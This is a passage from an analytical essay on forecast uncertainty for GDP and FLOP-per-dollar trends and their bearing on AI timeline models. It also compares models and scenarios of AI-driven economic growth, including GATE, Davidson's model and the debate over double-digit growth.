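| 25 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.9 to 3.4 |
| 50 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.7 to 2.4 | 1.2 to 2.9 |
| 75 | 1.5 to 2.4 | 0.5 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.7 |

The post-war range for ten-year growth is just under one percentage point either side of its centre, close to CBO's typical error. Beyond 25 years, the widened range spreads downward because the slow growth at the end of the sample might continue. Even when the range of growth rates narrows with time, the range of output levels can widen. Output per person at the top of the widened range is 1.4 times that at the bottom after 25 years, and four times after 75 years.

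In 2005, CBO published an 80% range for 75-year growth that nearly matches the range Müller and Watson calculate before widening, 1.3% to 2.5%. They attribute the match to two errors that offset each other. CBO treated the average growth rate and its variability as known, which makes a range too narrow, and left out any tendency for the economy to return to its earlier path, which makes the range too wide.

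### How often the ranges have held

Lunsford and West (2024), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, tested such ranges on about 150 years of data. They used 136 series covering ten variables, including output per person in 17 rich countries from 1871 to 2020. For each country, they fitted six models to the first 48 years and forecast average growth over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated the process until the data ran out. They ran the whole exercise twice, fitting the models to only the latest 48 years in one run and to all the data up to that point in the other.

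Each range should have contained the outcome 68% of the time. The paper's *Online-Only Appendix* (2024) gives the results for output per person. The table shows the median across countries and both versions of the test.

| Model of growth | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed average, unrelated yearly surprises | 65% | 70% | 43% |
| Fixed average, each year partly resembling the last | 70% | 72% | 58% |
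| Growth starts from the latest year's rate and drifts | 96% | 99% | 100% |
| Müller–Watson waves, fixed average | 69% | 69% | 58% |
| Müller–Watson waves, wandering average | 76% | 88% | 92% |
| Müller–Watson waves, persistence unknown | 71% | 65% | 45% |

Four of the six models did well at 10 and 25 years. The drifting model's ranges contained nearly every outcome, but only because they were very wide. For GDP growth and the five other variables that tend to return to an average, its 25-year ranges were typically 14 times as wide as the simplest model's. Lunsford and West therefore also used a score that penalises both misses and width, on which the drifting model did about five times worse.

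Ranges can perform well for the median country but poorly for others. In an earlier version of the paper, Lunsford and West (2021) found that ranges from the persistence-unknown model contained between 43% and 93% of outcomes at 10 and 25 years, depending on the country. For the United States, they contained 77% of outcomes at 25 years, so they were a little too wide. Lunsford and West couldn't explain why countries differed so much, so a modeller can't correct the range for a particular country in advance.

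The years used to fit the model also affect the range. When Lunsford and West started the data in 1919 instead of the 1870s, the typical 25-year range for output per person contained 96% of outcomes. The first models in that test were fitted to data that included the Depression and the Second World War, then used to forecast the much calmer decades after 1966. Fitting a model to a calm period could instead make its ranges too narrow.

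No model was reliable at 50 years, and even the 25-year results rest on few independent cases. A century of outcomes contains only four separate 25-year periods, and the 17 countries went through the same world wars and financial crisis. Lunsford and West therefore chose 68% ranges, because testing a 90% range would require more extreme outcomes than the data contain. A timeline model's 5% chance of a very early or very late date thus depends on parts of the GDP distribution that nobody has tested well.

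### Many countries at once

National growth rates move together over long periods, so a modeller who needs projections for several countries can't treat their errors as independent. Müller, Stock and Watson (2019), in *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, modelled output per person in 113 countries from 1900 to 2017. They split each country's path into a worldwide trend, which follows the average of the rich countries, and the country's position relative to that trend. These positions change so slowly that a typical gap would take more than two centuries to halve. In their model, the average correlation between two countries' 50-year growth is 0.59, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means moving in step. Adding up many countries therefore reduces uncertainty much less than it would if their errors were independent.

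Data from other countries help most where a country's own record is short or unusual. When the model uses only South Korea's past data, its central forecast puts South Korean output per person at more than six times the US level in a hundred years. Using data from all 113 countries avoids such implausible forecasts and usually narrows the ranges. For the United States, though, the 67% range for growth over 50 years is 0.6% to 2.7% a year, no narrower than the range Müller and Watson found from US data alone.

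Müller and colleagues also tested their model by fitting it to data up to 1977 and forecasting from there. Over the next twenty years, 57% of countries ended up in the lowest quarter of the outcomes predicted for their position relative to the trend, when about 25% should have. Forecasts starting in 1987 and 1997 did much better.

The width of the ranges also depends on a judgement about how much the worldwide trend can change, because the data provide almost no information about it. Under the main assumption, world output per person grows 1.1% to 3.0% a year over the next century. If the trend varies half as much as assumed, the range narrows to roughly 1.5% to 2.9%. If it varies 50% more than assumed, the range widens to 0.7% to 3.1%.

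Forecasters can also set the width of a range by surveying experts. *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth* (Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus, 2018) compares an expert survey with estimates from Müller and Watson's statistical method. Its main result for world output per person is growth of 2.1% a year from 2010 to 2100, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points, substantially more uncertainty than earlier forecasts implied. One standard deviation either side gives a range of 1.0% to 3.2%, and output per person in 2100 would be seven times as high at the top of that range as at the bottom. This range is close to that of the 113-country model, but both rely partly on the same statistical approach and much of the same history, and nobody can check either for decades.

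### The same rule for technology

The price of computation changes much faster than GDP, but the simplest GDP rule works for it too. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond applied it to technology costs in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016). They treated the logarithm of a cost as a random walk with drift, meaning that each year it moves by a steady trend plus a surprise, and later years don't undo the surprise. If *m* is the number of years used to estimate the trend, the typical error in the level after *h* years is

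typical error = *s* × √(*h* + *h*²/*m*)

This is the earlier GDP formula multiplied by *h*, which converts an error in average growth into an error in the level. The *h* term comes from surprises that accumulate after the forecast. The *h*²/*m* term comes from estimating the trend from limited data, and it is the larger term when the horizon is longer than the record.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on 53 technologies, including computer hardware, chemicals and solar panels. They repeatedly took a few years of past costs, forecast up to 20 years ahead and compared the forecasts with actual costs. Because no single technology offers many separate 20-year periods, they divided each error by the technology's own yearly scatter so that they could pool all the errors and check them against one predicted distribution. The errors matched that distribution well once they allowed for good years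 tending to follow good years. However, they had left out technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, so the test is less informative about the risk that progress never gets going or permanently stops.

### A 25-year range for FLOP per dollar

Suppose a modeller starts with Cotra's halving time of 2.5 years. Over 25 years the price halves ten times, so FLOP per dollar grows about 1,000-fold, or 3.0 orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's main record of GPU prices runs from 2006 to 2021, so *m* is 15.

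The yearly scatter, *s*, has to be assumed here, and this section uses 0.1 orders of magnitude. FLOP per dollar then typically changes by about a quarter more or less than the trend in a given year. Two comparisons suggest that this value is reasonable. The formula gives a typical error of a factor of 1.8 over five years, and Cotra's 2020 estimate for 2025 was off by a factor of 1.75 at October 2025 rental prices. Epoch AI's more recent series for AI chips varied somewhat more, by about 0.14 orders of magnitude either side of its trend.

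The typical error after 25 years is

0.1 × √(25 + 25²/15) = 0.82 orders of magnitude

About five-eighths of the variance comes from not knowing the trend. The resulting range corresponds to a halving time of 2.0 to 3.4 years.

NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) gives Lunsford and West's 68% range for annual growth in US GDP per person from 2021 to 2045 as 0.7% to 2.3%.

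| After 25 years | Central growth | Range expected to hold about two-thirds of the time | Width, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 1,000-fold | 160-fold to 6,700-fold | 1.6 |
| US output per person | 1.45-fold | 1.19-fold to 1.77-fold | 0.17 |

The range for FLOP per dollar is more than nine times as wide as the range for GDP. Uncertainty about population would widen the GDP range only slightly, to about 0.18 orders of magnitude. With a scatter of 0.14 instead of 0.1, the FLOP per dollar range would be 2.3 orders of magnitude wide. With either scatter, allowing for runs of good and bad years, as Farmer and Lafond did, would widen that range by roughly another third.

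Official high and low cases are a poor substitute for the GDP range. The US Social Security Administration's cases for the same period run from 1.2% to 2.1%, slightly more than half the width of Lunsford and West's range. The agency uses these scenarios to test the pension system's finances and assigns them no probabilities.

With Cotra's other settings unchanged, a target due in 2050 would arrive about three years late at the bottom of the range for FLOP per dollar and about two and a half years early at the top. The GDP range would move the date by about four months either way.

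This widens the whole forecast more when the modeller has a more precise estimate of the training requirement. Adding an independent error of 0.82 orders of magnitude widens the total by only 4% if the requirement is uncertain by three orders of magnitude either way, but by nearly 30% if it is uncertain by one. Hobbhahn's criticism therefore matters less for Cotra's model, which has a very wide spread of anchors, than for a model that estimates the requirement more precisely.

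### Inputs that err together

Drawing each input separately gives the wrong total when the same event moves several of them. For two inputs with typical errors *a* and *b*,

combined error² = *a*² + *b*² + 2 × correlation × *a* × *b*

Suppose FLOP per dollar is uncertain by 0.8 orders of magnitude and spending by 0.5. If the errors are uncorrelated, the combined error is 0.9. A correlation of 0.5 raises it to 1.1, and a correlation of −0.5 lowers it to 0.7.

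Errors in different inputs could be positively or negatively correlated. A recession cuts GDP, and firms usually cut investment by a larger proportion. If GDP were 5% lower than expected and hardware budgets 50% lower, effective compute would fall by 0.3 orders of magnitude, nearly all of it because of the smaller budgets. A model that varies GDP but keeps spending at a fixed share of it would show a loss of only 0.02. Falling demand would probably also make chips cheaper, offsetting some of the loss. In a boom, these effects reverse. In 2026, for example, heavy spending on AI pushed up memory prices and chip rents. Forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress probably err in the same direction, because a richer developer can run more experiments.

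The research on long-run ranges gives little help with these links. Müller and Watson forecast one variable at a time and describe important practical obstacles to forecasting several jointly. Lunsford and West also leave models with several variables to later work. A modeller can still avoid the worst mistake, which is to assume that the variables are unconnected. Each simulated future could begin with a random sequence of booms and slumps that affects GDP, budgets and chip prices together. The modeller would have to judge the sizes of those effects, but assuming no connection is a less plausible judgement.

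### Breaks in trend

A range built from past errors can allow for changes of trend like those in the data. Müller and Watson checked this with simulated economies whose average growth shifted about once a decade. With the largest shifts they tried, their 67% ranges contained 58% of outcomes before being widened and 67% after. But they acknowledge that any method can fail if a large enough break comes after the data end.

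Changes in volatility can also make a range misleading. Müller and Watson imagined a forecaster in 1946 who used US growth since 1901 to predict growth over the next 46 years. The 67% range would have been 0.1% to 3.7% a year. Actual growth was 2.1%, but the range would have been too wide to be much use for planning. If the forecaster had known how calm the post-war economy would be, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%.

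Processor clock speeds, which stalled after 2005, are the more dangerous case. Fitting a random walk with drift to the speeds of Intel's fastest chips from 1991 to 2005, with the same scatter of 0.1, gives a chance of about one in 3,000 that growth to 2020 would be as slow as it was. The formula includes only the uncertainty in the trend that comes from having short, noisy data, so it doesn't allow for a physical limit like the one that ended the strong and fairly steady growth in clock speeds.

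A modeller can add that risk separately. If there is a 1% chance each year that FLOP per dollar stops improving for good, there is a 22% chance that this happens within 25 years. Including the risk makes very late dates more likely and hardly changes the probability of early ones. The modeller has to base the 1% on knowledge of the technology, such as how few times number length can still be halved, because the fitted trend contains no information about this risk.

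### Short horizons and frequent updates

Forecasters can avoid much of the problem by looking only a few years ahead and revising often. With 15 years of data and a scatter of 0.1, the typical error in FLOP per dollar is a factor of about 1.5 after three years and 6.6 after 25. Short forecasts are also easier to test, since a century of data contains more than thirty separate three-year periods but only four of 25 years. If the ranges are too narrow, forecasters can find out within a few years and widen them.

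Planning to revise a forecast for 2050 helps people who can postpone a decision, but it doesn't make today's forecast more accurate. By 2040, with 30 years of data and ten years to go, the typical error in the 2050 level of FLOP per dollar would be 0.37 orders of magnitude instead of 0.82. Someone who must decide now whether to build a power station or start a long research programme still faces the full range.

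Frequent updates can also make a projection react to temporary changes. In March 2026 an H100 cost 1.6 times as much to rent as the earlier trend implied. A random walk with drift treats that surprise as permanent and lowers projected FLOP per dollar in every later year by the same factor, which would delay arrival in Cotra's model by six to nine months. If new factories end the memory shortage, later updates will reverse the change. Goldman's projected date for China to overtake the United States similarly moved in one direction and then the other. One safeguard is to choose the updating rule in advance, including how much of a sudden price change it treats as temporary, and test it on old data.

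## Models in which AI changes economic growth

The GDP growth ranges given so far all come from economies in which people did nearly all the thinking work, and timeline models forecast AI that could change that. Transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, would make growth ten times faster. But her model assumes that frontier GDP grows 3% a year until 2100, about fifty years after her median date for transformative AI, so that assumption must eventually be wrong if her forecast is right.

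This has a limited effect on the arrival date, because the model uses GDP only to cap spending before transformative AI exists. The 3% growth assumption therefore has to hold only until then. It could fail sooner, though, because less capable AI might already speed up the economy, which would raise spending on AI and bring transformative AI closer.

Cotra's model can't represent AI's effect on growth, because growth is an input. Davidson's 2023 model and GATE calculate growth from AI progress and feed it back into AI spending. Economists have also built models in which AI raises growth but growth has no effect on AI. These models are useful for studying wages and output, but they can't forecast when AI will arrive.

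### The loop in Davidson's model

Davidson wanted to know how quickly AI would go from being useful to being able to do all cognitive work. His loop has five steps:

1. Companies invest in chips, training runs and research. Spending grows moderately until AI is visibly valuable, then faster.
2. Spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms determine the effective compute of the largest training run.
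3. The size of that run determines the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. Under the original settings, performing all of them takes 10³⁶ FLOP. Performing a fifth of them takes about four orders of magnitude less, a distance that Davidson calls the FLOP gap.
4. Companies put AI to work on those tasks, as far as their chips allow. This raises output and speeds up research on chips and algorithms.
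5. Higher output pays for more investment, and each dollar now buys more effective compute.

Effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year under the original settings. At that pace, crossing the gap would take ten years, but Davidson's median was about three. The surge in spending and the automation of research account for most of the difference. Growth in output matters less, since even 10% annual growth makes an economy only a third larger in three years.

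### How GATE works

GATE has the same loop but replaces Davidson's preset spending paths with an imaginary planner, who divides world output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research on hardware and software. The planner chooses the split that maximises the value of consumption over time, giving less weight to later consumption.

Investment buys compute:

yearly change in *C* = *C* × growth of *S* − 0.3 × *C* + investment × *H* × *S*

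*C* is the world's stock of effective compute, *H* is hardware efficiency in FLOP a year per dollar, and *S* is software efficiency. Better software improves every installed chip, while better hardware improves only new ones. The world loses 30% of its stock each year as chips wear out or become obsolete. Rapid expansion costs extra, and at high rates this cost rises with about the fourth power of the pace.

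Research spending improves both kinds of efficiency. For hardware, the equation is

growth of *H* = θ × *H*^−φ × (research spending)^λ

and software follows the same form. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling research spending speeds up progress by only 10%. The φ term makes progress harder as it accumulates. A tenfold improvement slows further progress by 16% for hardware and by about half for software. The constant θ sets the starting pace, which is about 1.3-fold a year for hardware and twofold for software. Both slow down further as they approach assumed ceilings.

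Compute then automates tasks. Once training runs pass a starting threshold,

share automated = *f* + (1 − *f*) × (orders of magnitude past the threshold ÷ FLOP gap)

where *f* is the share that machines do already. With a FLOP gap of four, each further order of magnitude automates another quarter of the tasks that people did at the start. Running a model for longer on each problem can partly replace training. In one example in the *GATE* paper, 100 times as much computation per task is worth a tenfold larger training run.

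Automation raises output:

output = *A* × *K*^0.35 × (labour tasks)^0.65

labour tasks = (average over all tasks of (people + AI workers)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is ordinary capital and *A* is the general level of technology, which GATE holds fixed. The default ρ of −0.65 means that an abundance of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another. Part of the extra output then goes back into investment, completing the feedback loop.

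| Input | GATE's default |
|---|---|
| World labour force | 3.6 billion, growing 0.25% a year |
| World stock of ordinary capital | $450 trillion |
| Hardware efficiency | 10¹⁸ FLOP a year per dollar, with a ceiling of 10²³ |
| Research spending on hardware | $100 billion a year |
| Initial investment in compute | $200 billion a year |
| Discount rate on consumption | 5% a year |

Bottlenecks strongly limit output in GATE's production equations. Suppose AI labour became unlimited on 30% of tasks, all workers moved to the other 70%, and ordinary capital stayed fixed. Output would rise by at most 80%, or by at most 43% if workers couldn't change tasks. An 80% gain is growth of 22% a year if spread over three years, but only 4% a year if spread over fifteen. Double-digit growth in GATE therefore depends heavily on how fast automation comes, which depends on how much the planner invests.

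### Predicted and actual investment

GATE's planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24% of world output. The five technology firms that build most AI data centres spent just under $400 billion that year on capital of every kind. The prediction is therefore about 60 times too high (1.8 orders of magnitude), a far larger error than in any GDP projection examined here. Using GATE to correct the growth assumption would add a much larger error than it removed.

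Epoch AI says in the model's documentation that the results are conditional forecasts, not its own predictions, and that the numbers are much less reliable than the qualitative patterns. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, point out that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, so enormous spending to bring full automation forward could pay off if automation would capture much of that. They also call the model's default growth rate of 23% for 2027 extremely unlikely.

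Epoch AI built three optional additions to make the results less extreme. One stops developers from capturing all the benefits of their research, one makes investors unsure whether AI can automate more than 30% of tasks, and one prevents workers from changing tasks. The first barely changes initial investment. Adding the second lowers it from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending.

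Growth in the model is also fast with or without the three additions. In the default version, it can exceed 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of tasks. With all three additions switched on, growth is still 12% when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and it becomes explosive around full automation. Potlogea and Ho conclude that people who are confident either way are probably wrong. They also take the investment gap as some evidence that the world spends too little on AI.

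The gap is better evidence that the planner is a poor model of investors. In the default version, the planner knows in advance that full automation will work and collects all the benefits, whereas a company has to guess whether it will work, borrow money and share the gains with its customers.

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub similarly noted that the paper models only a planner, and he recommended adding taxes and subsidies to see how they change the path. He praised the paper's treatment of technology and thought it belonged in a good economics journal.

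Golub's most serious objection is that ρ stays the same however capable AI becomes. An AI that begins by doing routine work for experienced staff may later supervise or replace them, so the way people and AI depend on each other could change within the period the model covers. He thought many of the qualitative results might not hold if ρ changed. He also wanted a fuller treatment of new tasks that appear as AI takes over old ones, and a clearer account of the trade-off between training an AI model and running it for longer.

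### The dispute over double-digit growth

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that AI could push economic growth to around 10–15% a year. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) call growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which they would still consider massive. They think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they expect its effects on GDP growth to come with long and uneven delays.

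They recommend thinking about levels of output before growth rates. An economy that grows 4.7% a year doubles in 15 years, and one that grows 16.6% a year becomes ten times as large in that time. Many people who find 15% growth plausible might hesitate to predict that a country will be ten times richer by 2041.

Moll has also made a bet about explosive growth, with terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). Moll and one partner staked $240,000 against $60,000 from the philosopher William MacAskill and two others. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15% above the highest level it had reached by a year earlier, so a rebound from a recession doesn't count. At those odds, the bet favours MacAskill's side only if its chance of winning is above 20%, so the two sides presumably disagree about whether it is.

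*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic Institute paper, works out what various growth rates would require. It gives no probabilities for its three US scenarios.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | about 120% |
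| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The first three rows drive the result. To a first approximation,

rise in productivity ≈ 0.6 × share affected × share in use × gain

where 0.6 is labour's share of income and the gain is in natural logarithms. For the extreme scenario that is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 14%. Because the inputs multiply, halving any one of them halves the rise. The extreme scenario would just be enough for MacAskill's side to win, since its 15.4% is a logarithmic rate that corresponds to about 16% per person.

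Some forecasts fall in between. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) reports that Gad Levanon expects US growth of 3% to 4% a year through 2031 if there is no recession. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults about AI's abilities, use and effects. Running the median answers through the model gave a result close to the substantial scenario.

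### Bottlenecks, adoption and capital

The largest disagreement is about tasks that AI can't do. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a calculation by the economist Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If half of all inputs become unlimited and the other half stay fixed, output grows by a factor of

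2^(elasticity ÷ (1 − elasticity))

An elasticity of 0.2 gives Jones's 19% increase in output. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, at which output doubles. GATE's ρ implies about 0.6 for labour tasks, at which output almost triples. All three values describe an economy with bottlenecks and fall within the range that economists regard as reasonable. Much of this dispute therefore depends on an elasticity that nobody has measured for AI.

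Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, used US history to study bottlenecks and found that machines' productivity on a given task has risen at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. The gains from automation have therefore come mainly from moving tasks to machines that keep improving, while the tasks left to people are "weak links" that limit total output. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI, and that growth economists would have recognised its parts ten years ago. This objection is fair if AI and robots can eventually do the remaining tasks too, but it is weaker for the next few years because the robots must first be built.

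Adoption is a separate obstacle. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 people used AI for about a tenth of the work it could affect. The extreme scenario requires that share to reach 60% by 2030, and earlier technologies usually spread much more slowly. But they note that this would still be slower than the recent uptake of leading language models. Imas and co-authors distinguish AI that is competent at single tasks from AI that can coordinate work within a firm, according to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026). If the larger gains require the second ability, the number of people using chatbots is a poor guide to when those gains will come.

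Capital may be the tightest constraint on the extreme scenario. Productivity in that scenario is only 13% higher than without AI, and most of the remaining gain in GDP comes from a capital stock that is 56% larger. By a rough calculation, the United States would need about $65 trillion of extra capital by 2030. That is around $19 trillion a year for three and a half years, more than three times what American firms and households now invest. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that they assume more capital than historical saving rates would supply. They reason that investors around the world will finance computing capacity, which takes a year or two to build. Falling chip prices would also lower the cost, though their model doesn't separate chips from other capital.

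Moll and Imas list further conditions for double-digit growth. Somebody must buy the extra output, AI-driven cyberattacks must not destroy much of it, and AI must speed up technological progress by automating research. In the Anthropic Institute's model, faster research adds well under 1% to productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because physical work still limits research. Korinek and colleagues call this a likely lower bound, since their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation.

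A long list of conditions can make an outcome look less likely than it is. Five conditions with a 70% chance each would all hold only 17% of the time if they were independent, but these conditions aren't. AI good enough to automate research would probably also spread faster and attract more capital, so the chance that all five hold is higher than the product of their individual chances.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) reviewed nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and concluded that none was decisive. They argue mainly that companies could expand an AI workforce far faster than any human one. Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows explosive growth but doubt that the conditions for it will be met within 15 years. They make no claim about 2080 or 2100, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

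### Do the errors of the 2000s still apply?

CBO's January 2001 projection assumed that the computer boom would last, and it ended up 13% too high. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) use the light bulb as an example of an invention that raises productivity growth only while people are adopting it. Output per hour stays higher afterwards, but its growth returns to normal. They find that generative AI shares features with the dynamo and the microscope, which had longer-lasting effects on growth, but they consider its future effect on productivity uncertain.

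The economy has also changed little so far. Korinek and colleagues describe AI's measured effects on the labour market as muted, even though use has grown rapidly. AI-related capital spending added 1.39 percentage points to US growth over the year to September 2026, according to a Business Today figure quoted by EconoTimes. But that figure reflects the building of data centres and does not measure whether AI has made anyone more productive. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) warns that GDP statistics can overstate AI's immediate contribution in this way while missing its wider effects on productivity.

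However, normal economic data in 2026 are weak evidence against a later break from the growth trend. In the Anthropic Institute's model, the modest and extreme scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026 and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027, so 2026 GDP can't be used to tell them apart.

The best reason to set aside the track record of past projections is that AI could change what caused their errors. In CBO's 2005 projection, for example, the largest error was in hours worked. If companies can add AI workers by buying chips, the supply of labour will no longer depend mainly on population and participation, so an error range estimated from past participation rates won't apply.

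The statistical ranges have the same limitation. A year of 15% growth would exceed the post-war US average by more than five times the typical yearly deviation, so a range built from that record implies almost no chance of it. People are now betting on it at odds of four to one. Those odds may be much too generous, but we can't tell from the post-war record, because it contains no advanced AI.

Older history is more favourable to a break from trend, but it is hard to use. In *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, Tamay Besiroglu argued that growth sped up after both the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, and that some countries have reached double-digit growth rates while catching up with richer ones. However, the accelerations after farming and the Industrial Revolution took generations, and countries catching up could copy existing technology. His opponent,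 the economist Matt Clancy, noted that a model becomes less trustworthy the further a user takes it from the conditions it was built to explain, which applies to both sides of the debate.

CBO's record of forecast errors therefore still applies to the years before a break in growth, and a modeller should give the break its own probability instead of widening one range to cover both cases. Suppose there is a 90% chance that growth over the next decade falls in the ordinary distribution around 1.8% a year, and a 10% chance that it averages 15%. Including the 10% chance raises the median growth rate by only about a tenth of a percentage point, but it raises expected output after ten years by 24%. The 10% is a judgement about AI and can't be estimated from CBO's past errors.

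### Before and after arrival

Faster economic growth speeds up AI's arrival only slightly. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. If AI budgets rose in proportion, developers would gain 0.4 doublings of effective compute. AI would then arrive about three and a half months sooner under Cotra's settings, or about six weeks sooner if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, as Epoch AI's data imply.

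Growth would have to stay high for years to move the date by more than that. Ten years of growth at 15% instead of 3% would make the economy three times as large as it would otherwise be, which brings the date forward by a little over a year in Cotra's model. But the 2022 forecasting tournament defined transformative AI as a year of growth above 15%, so by that definition it would have arrived before most of the extra money was available.

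AI can make its successors arrive much sooner by helping with research, and this need not affect GDP. If AI makes AI progress 1.7 times as fast, as METR's recent report implies, and that speed-up lasts, a milestone that would otherwise be five years away arrives in about three. GATE is poorly suited to studying this because, as Potlogea and Ho explain, software in the model can improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000%.

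The dispute over growth directly affects the arrival date only when the definition of arrival includes growth, as Cotra's does. If Moll and Imas are right, AI able to do most cognitive work could arrive soon even though a tenfold acceleration in growth is more than 15 years away. If forecasters use the same name for both events, their disagreements about economics will look like disagreements about AI.

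Projections for the decade after advanced AI arrives have to address the dispute over how much AI will change growth. An economy growing 2% a year becomes 1.2 times as large in ten years. At 15% it becomes four times as large, and at 30% almost fourteen times. A range based on CBO's errors runs from about 1.1 to 1.3 times. A government estimating tax revenue, or how quickly the country could build power stations and robots, would need to plan for more than one growth path, and it could not use the errors of the 2000s to decide how much weight to give the fast ones.
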